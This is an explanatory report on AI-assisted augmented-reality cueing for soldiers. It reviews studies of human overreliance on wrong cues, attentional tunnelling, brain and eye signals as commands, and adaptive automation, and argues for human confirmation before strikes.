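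So nearly all the time that remains after a perfect cue is *a*, which includes the time spent checking. The cue spares the wearer the search but leaves the check, which she can skip to save more time. If the cues are usually right, skipping it rarely has bad consequences.

The model also covers streets with nobody to find. Warden (2024) explains in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* that ruling out a target means inspecting everything, which takes *a* + *nT*. Suppose the squad leader's street has 48 windows, doorways and rooftops, and each takes her 0.4 seconds. She needs about 19 seconds of inspection to rule out an armed person, but only about 10 on average to find one. If she assumes that an unmarked street is clear, she saves those 19 seconds but commits an omission error whenever the software has missed someone.

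Real searches are less orderly than this. A bright jacket catches the eye at once, and an experienced soldier looks at corners before blank walls. The equations are good enough to estimate how many seconds a search takes, but not to predict what an individual soldier will do on a particular street.

### When the arrow is wrong

Warden and colleagues then tested what happens when cues are sometimes wrong. Their participants were 56 civilian psychology students wearing Microsoft's HoloLens 2, an augmented-reality headset. Each student sat facing 48 objects built from coloured toy blocks, spread across 180 degrees at floor, table and shelf height. The headset showed a picture of one object for five seconds, and the student then had to find that object in the room.

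The students did 12 searches without help and 12 with each of three cues. A green arrow pointed towards the object whichever way the student turned, and became a circle when the student looked at the object. A minimap showed the room from above with a box around the object. An icon kept the object's picture in view but did not show where the object was.

For half the students, every cue was correct. For the other 28, two of the 12 cues of each type were wrong (about 17 per cent). In those trials the researchers replaced the target with a similar decoy, and the right answer was to select a plain blue block that meant "not present". The instructions warned these students, partly in capital letters, that the cues might not be reliable.

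Without any cue, students gave the right answer about 65 per cent of the time. The arrow raised this to 89 per cent when it was correct, but accuracy fell to 13 per cent when it pointed at a decoy. The icon helped less when correct, raising accuracy to 80 per cent, but accuracy fell only to 43 per cent when it was wrong.

The published text is inconsistent about the icon. It says that students overrode a wrong icon 43 per cent of the time, but also that they correctly answered "not present" in 57 per cent of those trials. The 57 per cent must be the error rate, because the paper also reports that students overrode a wrong cue 23 per cent of the time across all three cues. The rate for the minimap was about the same as the arrow's 13 per cent, and the average of 13, 13 and 43 is 23.

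Students took an average of 41 seconds to override a wrong arrow and 11 seconds to follow it. The difference was 23 seconds for the minimap and about 15 for the icon. They probably spent much of the extra time searching the rest of the room, since a student who doubted the decoy still had to check that the real target was nowhere else. The squad leader has a somewhat easier check, because she can reject the label "armed" as soon as she sees that the man is holding a pipe.

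The comparison also favors the icon because a wrong arrow pointed at the decoy, whereas the icon in those trials still showed the true target, which was missing from the room. Some of the icon's advantage may come from never having directed anyone to the wrong object. An assistant that chose the wrong man and displayed his picture might mislead people more than the icon did in these trials. An icon would also be more useful for finding a particular vehicle or a known individual than for finding a rifle, since a soldier doesn't need a picture to remember what a rifle looks like.

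Students also took roughly 15 seconds longer with the icon than with the arrow, and longer than with no cue at all. The arrow saved about 10 seconds compared with unaided searching. These times are approximate because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that the minimap saved 4 seconds, but also that it was only 2 or 3 seconds slower than the arrow.

### Choosing between speed and a second look

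A designer can use these results to estimate which cue would produce fewer errors at a given cue reliability, *r*:

$$\text{accuracy with arrow} = 0.89r + 0.13(1-r)$$

$$\text{accuracy with icon} = 0.80r + 0.43(1-r)$$

At the experiment's 83 per cent reliability, that is about 76 per cent for the arrow and 74 per cent for the icon. The arrow does better than unaided searching above about 68 per cent reliability, and the icon above about 59 per cent. The arrow does better than the icon above about 77 per cent reliability.

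But this counts every error as equally bad. An error on a correct cue means failing to pick out a real target. An error on a wrong cue usually means accepting a decoy, which for the squad leader is the man with the pipe. If the second kind of error costs *k* times as much as the first, the icon is the better choice when

$$k > \frac{(0.89-0.80)\,r}{(0.43-0.13)(1-r)} = \frac{0.3\,r}{1-r}$$

| Cue reliability | Accuracy with arrow | Accuracy with icon | Icon is better if *k* exceeds |
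|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 37% | 54% | 0.1 |
| 68% | 65% | 68% | 0.6 |
| 83% | 76% | 74% | 1.5 |
| 95% | 85% | 78% | 5.7 |
| 98% | 87% | 79% | 15 |

The 98 per cent row represents the training range from the earlier example, and the 31 per cent row represents the town. The arrow looks excellent on the range, but in the town both cues do worse than the 65 per cent that students managed unaided. A team that chose its display based on the range results would therefore choose wrongly for the town.

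The calculation's weakest assumption is that people treat each type of cue as these students did, however often the cue is wrong. People who see many wrong cues usually start checking more, so the arrow would probably do better in the town than the table shows. When cues are 98 per cent reliable, people might check even less than the students did. The calculation also does not account for time, and it relies on a nine-point difference between the cues when they were correct. If the true difference were five points, the break-even value of *k* at 83 per cent reliability would drop from 1.5 to 0.8.

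The right value of *k* depends on what the soldier is about to do. For moving behind a wall, *k* is well below 1, and the arrow is the obvious choice. For firing, most people would put *k* far above 1.5. Even then, the icon is hardly a safeguard, because students using it still got 57 per cent of the wrong-cue trials wrong. An arrow can reasonably be used to show the soldier where to look, but firing needs a separate check.

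### Threats that carry no mark

The students had only one thing to find, but the squad leader must also notice the rifleman in the doorway, whom the assistant hasn't marked. Attentional tunnelling means attending to what a display marks at the expense of everything else in view. If she attends only to the marked roof, the rifleman could kill her.

The classic studies are about 25 years old. Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and F. J. Seagull published a study in 1999 of how a cue's position affects where people direct their attention. In Yeh and Wickens's *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, some of which were cued. The cues were correct either 100 or 75 per cent of the time, although Warden and colleagues later gave the lower figure as 85 per cent. Yeh and Wickens's *Effects of Cue Reliability,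 Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (2000) describes a very similar experiment, also with 16 military personnel. The two papers may well report on the same people, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Yeh (2000) reports in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* that cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. People noticed the unexpected targets more often when the cues were only partly reliable. This implies that improving the software could make an unmarked rifleman harder to notice, because every correct mark gives the wearer another reason to look only where the marks are.

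According to Warden and colleagues' account of this research, soldiers did better with a head-mounted display than a handheld one when the arrow cueing them was right, but worse when it pointed at something that wasn't a target. The head-mounted cues also made them more likely to miss dangerous targets that had no cue. In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) ran two experiments on the trade-off between clutter in front of the eyes and time spent glancing down at a handheld screen.

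A more recent study, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* by Gardony, Okano and colleagues, did not find clear tunnelling. In the study, 40 active-duty soldiers wore a virtual-reality headset and guarded an entry point. A figure in camouflage walked towards them through a crowd, and they had to decide from his camouflage pattern whether he was a friend or an enemy. They also had to report a civilian who appeared in a nearby window. In one block of trials a yellow box surrounded the figure, in another he had a soft glow, and in a third he was unmarked.

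The soldiers reported 87.5 per cent of the civilians in the windows, with no notable difference between the displays. Gardony and colleagues suggest that the test may have been too easy because the civilian kept moving, could appear in only four windows, and appeared in about 80 per cent of trials, so soldiers had reason to expect him. There was a hint of a problem with the soft glow, as soldiers using it reported 90 per cent of civilians who appeared at a set time but 81 per cent of those who appeared only while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure.

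The marks were also unreliable. At any moment the software falsely highlighted three or four civilians as well as the one real figure, so only around 20 to 25 per cent of the marks were correct. If Yeh is right that unreliable cues cause less tunnelling, soldiers given these marks would be expected to keep looking around. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how soldiers would behave with a good assistant.

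Warden tested this again in three experiments, using a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a moving virtual scene. People searched for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and for a less expected but more important target, which was never cued. Cues sped up the search, but people tended to follow wrong ones. There was also a trend towards missing the important target, but the evidence for it was weaker than in the early studies.

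The HoloLens 2 can draw graphics across only about 43 degrees, so it can't outline someone behind the wearer. To address this, Warden's experiments also tested combining an arrow showing the target's general direction with a mark showing its exact location. The combination helped most in the headset, where the target was often out of view, but it made participants slightly more likely to follow wrong cues.

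Showing fewer marks should leave the soldier more attention for everything else. Livingston, Ai and colleagues (2011), in *User interface design for military AR applications*, describe a filter that hides objects irrelevant to the soldier's area of operations. Infantry officers had told them that they most wanted to see the position of friendly forces, but the filter always shows known enemy positions because hiding one could be fatal. A false enemy mark would therefore be among the last things removed, so such a filter should give unconfirmed marks an expiry time.

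### Maps, X-ray views and misplaced marks

If marks laid over the scene discourage checking, one possible solution is to move the advice to a map. Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, compared an overlay with a map and expected the overlay to do better. Their 32 participants were civilians aged 18 to 28 who wore an Apple Vision Pro in a two-storey building. They had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines would serve them soonest, counting both the walk and the queue.

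An X-ray view showed the machines and queues in their real positions, as if the walls were transparent. A minimap showed the same information from above. In half the trials, an AI suggested a machine. Of every eight suggestions, five were the best choice, two were mediocre and one was the worst.

With the X-ray view, people accepted an average of 1.41 of the three poor suggestions, compared with 0.72 with the minimap. They also rejected good advice more often. Median accuracy, counting a mediocre choice as half correct, was 0.70 with the X-ray view and 0.88 with the minimap, yet people felt equally confident with both. A wearer may therefore not notice that they are relying too much on an overlay.

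The X-ray view's poor results may have come from how hard it made the options to judge, rather than from placing the advice in the scene. Even without the AI, median accuracy was 0.66 with the X-ray view and 0.88 with the minimap. In the X-ray view, figures in the queues hid one another, and a machine behind a wall looked close even if the route to it was long. People who cannot judge the options have good reason to rely on a suggestion. But a map protects the user only if it contains the evidence needed for the check. Warden and colleagues' minimap showed where an object was but did not help identify it, and students followed it to the decoy almost as readily as they followed the arrow. A map might show a squad leader enough to check a suggested route, but a dot on a map does not help a soldier decide whether a man is holding a rifle.

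The X-ray view's one clear advantage was that people were better afterwards at pointing to where their chosen machine was. Liu and colleagues suggest that overlays may suit moving and acting more than choosing, which would be a reason to let soldiers switch between views.

A cue can also identify the right person but appear in the wrong place. In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such errors with 29 American soldiers. The soldiers sat at a monitor and steered a simulated thermal sensor to find the one person with a rifle in an arc of unarmed people. Some cues were exact, and others were off by 1, 3 or 5 degrees.

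At the longest range, a cue with a 1-degree error saved soldiers 18 seconds over searching unaided, and one with a 5-degree error saved 13. With the 5-degree error, they took about 8 seconds longer than with a perfect cue. At the closest range, cues saved around 4 seconds and the size of the error hardly mattered. Without cues, soldiers found and correctly marked the distant target within a minute in 71 per cent of trials, and even the worst cues raised that to about 95 per cent.

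A misplaced cue was often closer to an unarmed person than to the gunman, but these soldiers did not simply accept whoever stood under the mark. They could zoom in with a button to check for a weapon, and someone nearby always had one. The scoring allowed a margin of 1.35 degrees either side of the target, so a soldier who picked a neighbour under a 1-degree error could still have counted as correct. That does not explain the good results at 3 and 5 degrees. The experiment did not test false marks in scenes where nobody was armed, which is the problem the squad leader faces.

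At 150 metres, an error of 3 degrees moves an outline by nearly 8 metres, far enough to put it on the next roof. If the system detects that its position estimate is poor, a wide ring that the soldier has to search is safer than a tight outline around one man.

### Four ways to get the wearer to check

People misread probabilities, so showing soldiers how uncertain the software is may not prevent overreliance. Gardony, Whitig and Okano raise this concern about threat assessments that include an estimate of the software's uncertainty. In their virtual-reality experiment, people relied more on the assessments when targets were far away and hard to make out. That is sensible if the software can still detect what the person can't. But a distant target also takes up fewer pixels in the camera image, so soldiers may rely more on the assistant when it has the least information.

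The squad leader may also mistake a classification score of 0.71 for a 71 per cent chance that the man is armed. In a town with few armed people, the real chance could be much lower. A plain description such as "long object, too far to identify" would give her a reason to look again. Researchers still need to measure how many seconds such displays add to a soldier's decision.

Showing the evidence is more promising when there is evidence to show. The icon is a rough test of this. It led to more rejections of wrong cues, but searches took about 15 seconds longer than with the arrow. Written reasons may be worse than pictures. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations of an AI's advice made people more likely to accept it uncritically. For the man on the roof, an enlarged picture from the thermal camera would still show the pipe as only six pixels. The squad leader could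 usefully see from it that nobody can yet know what he is holding, but she would need her optic or the drone to find out.

Delaying the cue gives the wearer time to look before a mark draws her eye. At 0.4 seconds per object, a five-second delay would let her inspect about 12 of the 48 places on her street, perhaps including the doorway. But she could lose up to five seconds every time, which is far too long if the rifleman is already taking aim. An assistant could instead hold back a cue until her gaze suggested she needed help, provided it read her gaze correctly. None of the experiments described here tested a delay, so five seconds is only a starting point for trials.

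Some indirect evidence supports asking wearers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. In Liu and colleagues' study, 22 of the 32 participants said that with the minimap they usually made their own choice and then compared it with the AI's. With the X-ray view, people often started from the AI's suggestion. After the researchers subtracted the time spent turning to find the first two machines, decisions with AI took 12.1 seconds with the minimap and 11.2 with the X-ray view. Judging first may have added about a second, but the displays differed in too many other ways to be sure. The study also didn't require participants to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

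If the squad leader had to do a full unaided search before every cue, she would lose the ten seconds or so that an arrow saves. It would be better to split the cue in two. The glasses would immediately draw a plain outline around the man on the roof, with no colour or word to suggest that he is armed. She would then look through her optic and record "weapon", "no weapon" or "can't tell" before the assistant showed its label. She would keep most of the saving in search time without the label influencing what she saw.

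With the split cue, the soldier would have to make the check herself, which at the ten seconds assumed earlier would take about as much time as the outline saved. She has time for that when a man on a roof is doing nothing threatening, but not when someone across the street is raising a rifle. In the second case, the assistant should sound a warning and show the direction at once, so that she can take cover before deciding anything else.

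## Using brain, muscle and eye signals as commands or target reports

To record "weapon" or "no weapon" after looking through her optic, the squad leader needs a free hand or a moment to speak, and under fire she may have neither. Brain, muscle or eye signals could send her answer to the assistant faster. But some of these signals would also include reactions she didn't choose to report. If the assistant mistook one for an order, it could send a drone somewhere only because something there had caught her attention.

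### Deliberate and involuntary signals

A deliberate signal is one the wearer makes on purpose, like pressing a button. The simplest is a pinch. Software compares muscle signals from an EMG wristband with signals from the pinches it was trained on, and if the match is close enough, the assistant carries out the command. The wearer uses the same muscles to grip her rifle, so a sudden tightening of her hand could register as a pinch.

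A soldier can select a button by holding her gaze on it. The eye tracker times the gaze, and the assistant selects the button after, say, 0.8 seconds. The drawback is that people also look at things they don't want to select, which designers call the Midas touch problem.

To give a trained brain command, a soldier might imagine moving her right hand. This weakens a rhythm in the EEG over the part of the brain that controls that hand, and software trained on her earlier attempts detects the change. Giving the command usually takes practice and a few seconds of concentration, and some people never manage it reliably. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), still counts control of uncrewed vehicles among the most probable military uses of brain–computer interfaces.

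Involuntary signals occur whether or not a soldier wants to report anything. Her pupils widen, her hand tightens, or her brain responds within half a second to something she has been looking for. The same sensor can record both involuntary and deliberate signals. A wristband, for example, detects a flinch as well as a pinch of the fingers meant as a command.

Gaze is especially hard to interpret. Sharma, Martínez Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Target and Non-Target Fixations with EEG and Eye Tracking*, had 36 civilian volunteers search pictures on a screen for a tool or an icon. The length of a look alone distinguished the searched-for object from other objects 70.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People look longer at what they hope or fear to find, so an assistant that treats long looks as commands will sometimes act when the wearer is merely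 interested.

### How a glance becomes a report

An event-related potential is a small change in the brain's voltage that follows an event, such as the eyes landing on a rifle. The best-known example, the P300, is a positive swing that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare and relevant to the task. The squad leader's brain would probably produce one for a rifle, but it could also produce one for a child running into the street or for a missing member of her squad.

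Sharma and colleagues recorded such responses with a cap of 20 electrodes and conductive gel, which took about 20 minutes to prepare. The equipment sampled the voltage 500 times a second, while an eye tracker recorded when the gaze settled on each object. Software filtered out slow drifts and mains hum, removed activity that looked like blinks, heartbeats or muscles, and extracted the segment of the recording for each look.

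What remains is still mostly brain activity that has nothing to do with the object. The traditional remedy is to average many responses, because the unrelated activity differs from one look to the next and partly cancels out. If *σ* is its typical size and *N* the number of responses, then

$$\text{remaining noise} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A brain response of 5 microvolts is hard to see against background activity of 15 microvolts. Averaging the signal over 100 looks reduces the background to 1.5 microvolts, so the response stands out. A laboratory volunteer can look at 100 rifles, but the assistant would have to detect the response from a single glance.

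Classification is an attempt to do that. Researchers give the software many labelled looks, some at targets and some not, and it learns which voltages, at which electrodes and moments, best separate them. In the simplest version it then scores a new look by adding up those measurements, *x*, each multiplied by a learned weight, *w*:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

If *s* passes a threshold, the software reports a target. To put the report on a map, the assistant combines gaze direction with the helmet's position and an estimate of distance. An error in any of these would misplace the report, just as it would misplace an outline.

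Sharma and colleagues tested their classifier on people it had learned from and got 72.5 per cent accuracy from EEG alone and 78.9 per cent from EEG and gaze together. Accuracy rose to 83.6 per cent when they trained it on one group of people and tested it on others, probably because it then had about 6,000 training examples instead of fewer than 200. It did worse on workshop scenes after training on computer desktops, so a classifier trained on a range may also do worse in a town.

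Those scores also overstate how well the method would work for a soldier. Half of the looks in the test were at targets, because the researchers discarded most of the looks at other things. The classifier used each whole look, including its length, so it could not have reported a result until the look ended. The volunteers clicked on each target once they found it, so some of the difference between the two kinds of look may come from preparing to move their hand.

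Eye movements also complicate EEG because they produce their own voltages. *Eccentricity Confound in EEG-based Visual Attention Decoding from Gaze-Fixated Neural Tracking* (2026) reports that software matched people's EEG to the video they were watching with 67 per cent accuracy when they could look around freely and 62 per cent when they held their gaze still. The two conditions involved different groups, of 19 and 14 people respectively, and each match used 45 seconds of EEG. Still, if part of the useful signal comes from the eyes, an eye tracker might supply that part without electrodes.

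### From DARPA's threat warning to the Army's glasses

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used brain responses to find threats in its Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System. A wide-angle camera scanned the landscape, and software picked out possible threats. An operator in an EEG cap viewed images of them at about ten a second, and a classifier kept those that set off a strong brain response. DARPA announced in 2012 that the camera and software produced 810 false alarms an hour without an operator and five with one, and that the full system recognised 91 per cent of targets.

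That result is impressive for a person at a screen with nothing else to do. The software had already discarded most of the harmless scenery, so the brain only had to sort pictures that were fairly likely to matter. If glasses read a soldier's response to everything she looks at, her brain would have to sort through far more harmless scenery.

The Army Research Laboratory pursued that harder version in a ten-year neuroscience programme that ended in 2020. Its *Army researchers train tech tools based on Soldier sensory data* (2021) describes a "human-interest detector" built on EEG and a follow-on project, Tactical Awareness via Collective Knowledge, which aims to measure and improve what a squad knows about its surroundings. In *Cognition and Neuroergonomics Collaborative Technology Alliance Final Report*, Touryan and Lee (2021) propose a system that uses an eye tracker and the soldier's position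 to locate what the soldier is looking at, scores the brain's response with a classifier, and puts the object on a shared map, tagged as noticed by one soldier or several.

In a virtual test, one group looked for motorcycles and the other for Humvees. When the researchers combined the brain scores for each type of object, the target type predominated near the top of each group's ranking, so the combined scores showed what each group was looking for. But combining scores is a form of averaging, and it is much easier to detect a squad's interest in Humvees than to detect that a particular glance fell on one.

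Two articles by Kris Osborn describe the more ambitious version. In Fox News, he describes a device that attaches to a soldier's glasses and picks up neurological responses, and suggests that the pooled data could be used to dispatch a drone, call for air support or direct fire from the ground. The National Interest's *The U.S. Army Wants to Merge AI and the Human Brain* describes a scenario in which a drone sets off automatically after soldiers react to movement in a window. Both articles rely on interviews with the laboratory's scientists and are evidence of what the researchers hoped for. Jonathan Touryan told Osborn that his team was still adapting a sensor.

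These signals are also hard to record from a soldier on foot. Touryan and Lee's programme studied the false signals from walking, neck muscles and swaying cables, and tried pairs of electrodes that would let software subtract the effects of movement. Weight is another limit. The National Academies cite a finding that new devices should add no more than 1 kilogram to the helmet or 2 kilograms to the pack.

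### Where Firefox stands

DARPA's Firefox programme would replace the electrodes with light. A fibre on the scalp sends infrared light into the head, and an instrument detects the tiny movements that nerve cells' membranes make as they fire. DARPA says its experimental models have a single sensor channel and already produce more data than ordinary digital computers can comfortably handle. Firefox would develop scanners that read several places in the brain and analog processors fast enough to handle their data.

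DARPA's Firefox programme is at a very early stage. DARPA's *Proposer Day* (2026) announces a meeting for interested companies on 21 September and describes the formal request for proposals as "planned". In August, The Sociable's *DARPA ‘Firefox’ to advance brain-computer interface speed, scale & performance* (2026) quoted a long-term goal of 100 channels, each resolving 50 microns. The amended notice, DARPA's *Firefox Proposers Day* (2026), asks more loosely for many channels and single-neuron resolution. It sets out three one-year phases and does not expect contractors to do research on people or animals.

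If work on Firefox starts in 2027, its three years will end in 2030 with components and a case for building an interface. That is probably too late for the Soldier Borne Mission Command glasses, so the people who approve them should not count on it. Johns Hopkins APL was already working on optical sensing under DARPA's previous attempt, *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*, which is complete. Better sensors could reduce false alarms, but without much more research they would not reveal whether the squad leader's brain had responded to a gunman or a lost child.

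### One threat in a thousand glances

Suppose that one glance in 1,000 falls on a threat. A detector picks up 90 per cent of threats and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of everything else. These numbers are invented, and rather generous. In 1,000 glances the detector would produce on average 0.9 true reports and 50 false ones:

$$\text{share of reports that are right} = \frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 999} \approx 1.8\%$$

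That is about 55 false reports for each true one. People shift their gaze around three times a second, so one soldier would make 1,000 glances in less than six minutes and generate about nine false reports a minute. A squad of nine would generate about 80 a minute, and the squad leader in the earlier example had time to check two.

For half the reports to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent without the detector missing more threats. Sharma and colleagues' best classifier was 83.6 per cent accurate. If it erred at the same rate on targets and other objects, it would raise false alarms on 16.4 per cent of harmless glances, and only about one report in 200 would be right.

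Designers can add a second source of evidence. The table is based on the same hypothetical detector. Where it includes camera software, this is the software from the first section, which marks 90 per cent of armed people and 2 per cent of unarmed ones.

| What a report requires, per 1,000 glances | True reports | False reports | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain response | 0.90 | 50 | 1.8% |
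| A brain response and a software mark, with unrelated errors | 0.81 | 1.0 | 45% |
| The same, but the brain responds to half of the software's false marks | 0.81 | 10 | 7.5% |
| Responses from two of three soldiers, with unrelated errors | 0.97 | 7.2 | 12% |
| A brain response, then a deliberate check that is right 95% of the time | 0.86 | 2.5 | 26% |

Adding the camera software helps less if its errors are related to the soldier's, as they probably would be. A pipe that resembles a rifle can fool both. Worse, the glasses may draw a red outline around a man before the soldier looks at him. A P300 occurs in response to something rare and important to the task, such as that outline, so the detector could treat her reaction to the software's mark as support for the mark. To get independent evidence, a designer has to measure the response before the wearer sees any cue. Pooling three soldiers'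 responses has a similar weakness, and it also requires all three to look at the same thing.

A deliberate check raises the share of correct reports from under 2 per cent to about a quarter, which is still far too low for firing. If each check takes ten seconds, nine false reports a minute would need 90 seconds of checking every minute. Another filter therefore has to reduce the number of eye-movement reports before the wearer is asked to confirm them.

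### Whether a reaction can be a decision

Osborn's Fox News article mentions capturing a signal "before the brain can cognitively do something". Neuroscientists dispute how the P300 relates to awareness. The squad leader may well be aware of the man on the roof by the time the P300 appears, but she has not yet decided what to do about him. A response 300 milliseconds into a glance leaves her no time to check whether the assistant is wrong and no chance to refuse, so it cannot count as approval.

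An assistant that acts on a soldier's brain response removes the stage at which she could have stopped. Much of what she does under fire also comes before deliberation. If she sees a muzzle flash, she may turn and aim before she could put a reason into words, and everyone would still treat the shot as hers. But she has to make that movement herself, and people can usually cancel a movement until about a fifth of a second before it begins. She had also already judged the street to be dangerous, which is why her finger was near the trigger.

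The brain response also doesn't show what the soldier has decided to do. Suppose her platoon leader has told her to look out for the man who mends the water tanks, so that nobody shoots him. When she spots him, her brain may respond much as it would to a gunman. The classifier can detect only that she has spotted someone she was looking for, not whether she wants to protect him or kill him.

A soldier can reasonably agree before a patrol to let her glasses save a picture of whatever catches her attention, because she knows what that involves. She cannot agree in the same way to a strike on whoever surprises her later, because she does not know who that will be or who will be standing behind them. Mantellassi and Madziwa also question whether soldiers could freely refuse such equipment.

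Their larger concern is human control. They argue that joining people more closely to machines may obscure where the machine's input ends and human judgement begins. Faster, easier exchange could also leave less time for thought and give algorithms more influence over the outcome. They also warn that operators might be unable to tell machine inputs from their own thoughts. That warning fits devices that stimulate the brain much better than glasses that only read it. But the red outline shows how software can blur the boundary without any stimulation, by prompting a reaction and then counting it as human judgement. The primer surveys possible risks and reports no experiment on how often this happens.

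Supporters of these interfaces reply that the alternative may be a system with no human contribution. DARPA's Emondi said in ASIS International's *Thought Controlled Drones* that future conflicts may unfold too quickly for people to manage "with current technology alone". Touryan told The National Interest that algorithms are traditionally rigid, whereas humans are very good at understanding changing environments. On this view, reading what soldiers notice keeps human perception in a system that would otherwise rely on the software's scores.

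This is a good argument for using the signals to find things. The assistant has not marked the rifleman in the doorway, and the squad leader's response to him could prompt the camera software to examine the doorway again. It is a poor argument for using them in engagement, because her perception would be used without her judgement. Reading the brain might also save only half a second or so over a button press, and a proper check would still take ten seconds.

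### An experiment with misleading AI

EEG might instead help by revealing that a person doubts the AI's advice. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, a study funded by Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Their 17 volunteers, whose average age was 24, sat in a laboratory wearing a virtual-reality headset and a 32-electrode cap, and watched the ground from a simulated drone.

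A coloured reticle appeared over each object, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. The researchers had told the volunteers that the AI was imperfect and that they should judge for themselves. The volunteers had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target", and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They completed six blocks of 50 objects, three in simulated daylight and three in near-darkness.

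Afterwards, the researchers trained a classifier for each person on the EEG around the moment the reticle appeared. They then simulated teams by combining the recorded answers of every possible group of two, four, six or eight people. The volunteers never worked together. In the dark, teams of eight scored as follows:

| How the simulated team decided | All trials | Trials with a wrong AI cue |
|---|---|---|
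| Majority vote | 89.4% | 42.6% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 91.1% | 54.4% |
| EEG classifiers only | 91.4% | 68.3% |
| Stated confidence and EEG combined | 93.3% | 63.2% |

When the AI was wrong, people mostly followed it, and adding more people to the vote did not help. The EEG method did considerably better, though a team's best individual still reached 82.6 per cent. Average brain responses to targets and non-targets differed even in trials where people followed the wrong cue. Baker and colleagues conclude that the visual part of the brain had registered the object correctly and the error arose later.

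That would be an important finding if it holds, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Judging by the accuracies, the AI was wrong in about one trial in six, or roughly 25 of the 150 that each person did in the dark. Baker and colleagues stress that they simulated over 11.7 million team decisions, but these all reuse the answers of 17 people, so they add no new evidence about anyone's brain.

The classifier may also have had an unfair advantage. After tuning it, the researchers applied it to all of a person's valid trials, apparently including those used to train it, which would inflate its score. They describe it as predicting whether an answer was correct but then count its output as a vote for "target" or "non-target", and do not make clear how they converted one into the other. If the conversion used the person's button press, the method was less independent of behaviour than they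 claim.

Stated confidence was also useful. In the trials with a wrong cue, people who reported very low confidence were right only about 31 per cent of the time. There were two possible answers, so reversing theirs would have been right about 69 per cent of the time, close to the classifier's 68 per cent in those trials. Nobody could do this in the field without knowing that the cue was wrong. But to show that EEG adds something, researchers should compare it with a well-designed use of low confidence, which doesn't require an EEG cap.

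The EEG method's score on wrong cues also fell to 60.7 per cent for teams of two, and a squad leader is only one person. The study did not test anyone who was walking, under fire or wearing the equipment for hours. Baker and colleagues suggest using the signal to prompt people to think again, and they plan a live test. Prompting is a suitable use for such an uncertain signal, because a mistaken prompt only makes someone check again.

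### Which signals may do what

The table gives a starting point for a device like the squad leader's. It sets stricter limits on signals that she cannot help giving.

| Signal | Enough by itself for | Needs a second, deliberate act for |
|---|---|---|
| Brain response, pupil size or brief glance | Saving a picture, or having the camera software look again | Anything others can see, any drone, any weapon |
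| Held gaze | Highlighting a button or an object | Selecting it |
| Wrist pinch | Changing the display, or accepting a proposal to send an unarmed drone | Sharing the label "armed", any strike |
| Trained brain command | Changing the display when both hands are busy | Everything else |

The second act has to come through a different channel, after the wearer has had a chance to look. A gaze and a pinch within the same half-second count as one act, because one startle could produce both. For a strike, the second act should be a guarded physical switch that no bio-signal can operate. The ordinary program between the AI agent and the drones should enforce this, so that neither a misread pinch nor an inference by the agent can bypass it.

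These rules have drawbacks. If the squad leader notices the rifleman but is hit before she can report him, her squad will not get the warning that her brain response might have given them. A soldier with injured hands could not order a drone strike. Some armies may decide to let an involuntary response send an unconfirmed warning to nearby soldiers. They should first measure the false-alarm rate on people walking through a crowded street, because a squad that received 80 false warnings a minute would soon start ignoring the warnings.

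The assistant can require less evidence to stop an action than to start one. If the wearer's signals suggest doubt while a strike is awaiting her confirmation, the assistant could pause and show her the picture again. Most false pauses would delay the strike by a few seconds, but against an incoming drone that delay could kill her, so defensive systems need an exception. An enemy could also trigger pauses deliberately. Mantellassi and Madziwa note that researchers have shown how attackers could feed false signals into connected brain–computer interfaces, and a false sign of doubt could delay a weapon when she urgently needs it.

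The wearer should be able to switch off the reading of involuntary signals without losing the rest of the display. A record of everything that caught her attention would help investigators reconstruct a wrong strike and determine who was responsible for a misread signal. The same sensors might also estimate her fatigue. But such a record would be unusually intimate for an employer to hold. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports that some scientists fear the ability to monitor soldiers' mental states may outpace the protection of that data. Deleting unconfirmed responses after a few minutes would protect her better, but it would also remove evidence that could have cleared her.

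## Letting the assistant adapt to the soldier's fatigue and workload

The squad leader has been awake for nineteen hours and probably needs longer to check a cue than she did in the morning. If the assistant could measure this slowdown, it could send her fewer cues or clear part of her display. This is adaptive automation, which changes how much it does according to the user's state or the situation. The levels of authority discussed earlier stay fixed however tired she is.

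The main difficulty is that the soldier needs help most when she is overloaded, which is also when she is least likely to notice that the assistant has helped in the wrong way. Better sensors would not solve this problem.

### How the loop works

Adaptive automation runs in a loop. Sensors measure something about the wearer, software infers a state such as "overloaded", and a rule changes the display or the division of work between the wearer and the assistant. The wearer then behaves differently, and the sensors measure the result.

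An experiment from the early 2000s shows the steps. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, had undergraduates do several flight-like tasks at once on a computer. EEG electrodes at four places on the scalp recorded three rhythms: theta (about 4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (13 to 30). Software combined their strengths into one score:

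$$\text{engagement} = 20 \times \frac{\text{beta}}{\text{alpha} + \text{theta}}$$

It calculated the score over the previous 20 seconds, updated it every two seconds, and used it to switch one task, tracking, between manual and automatic. The aim was to keep the student moderately engaged.

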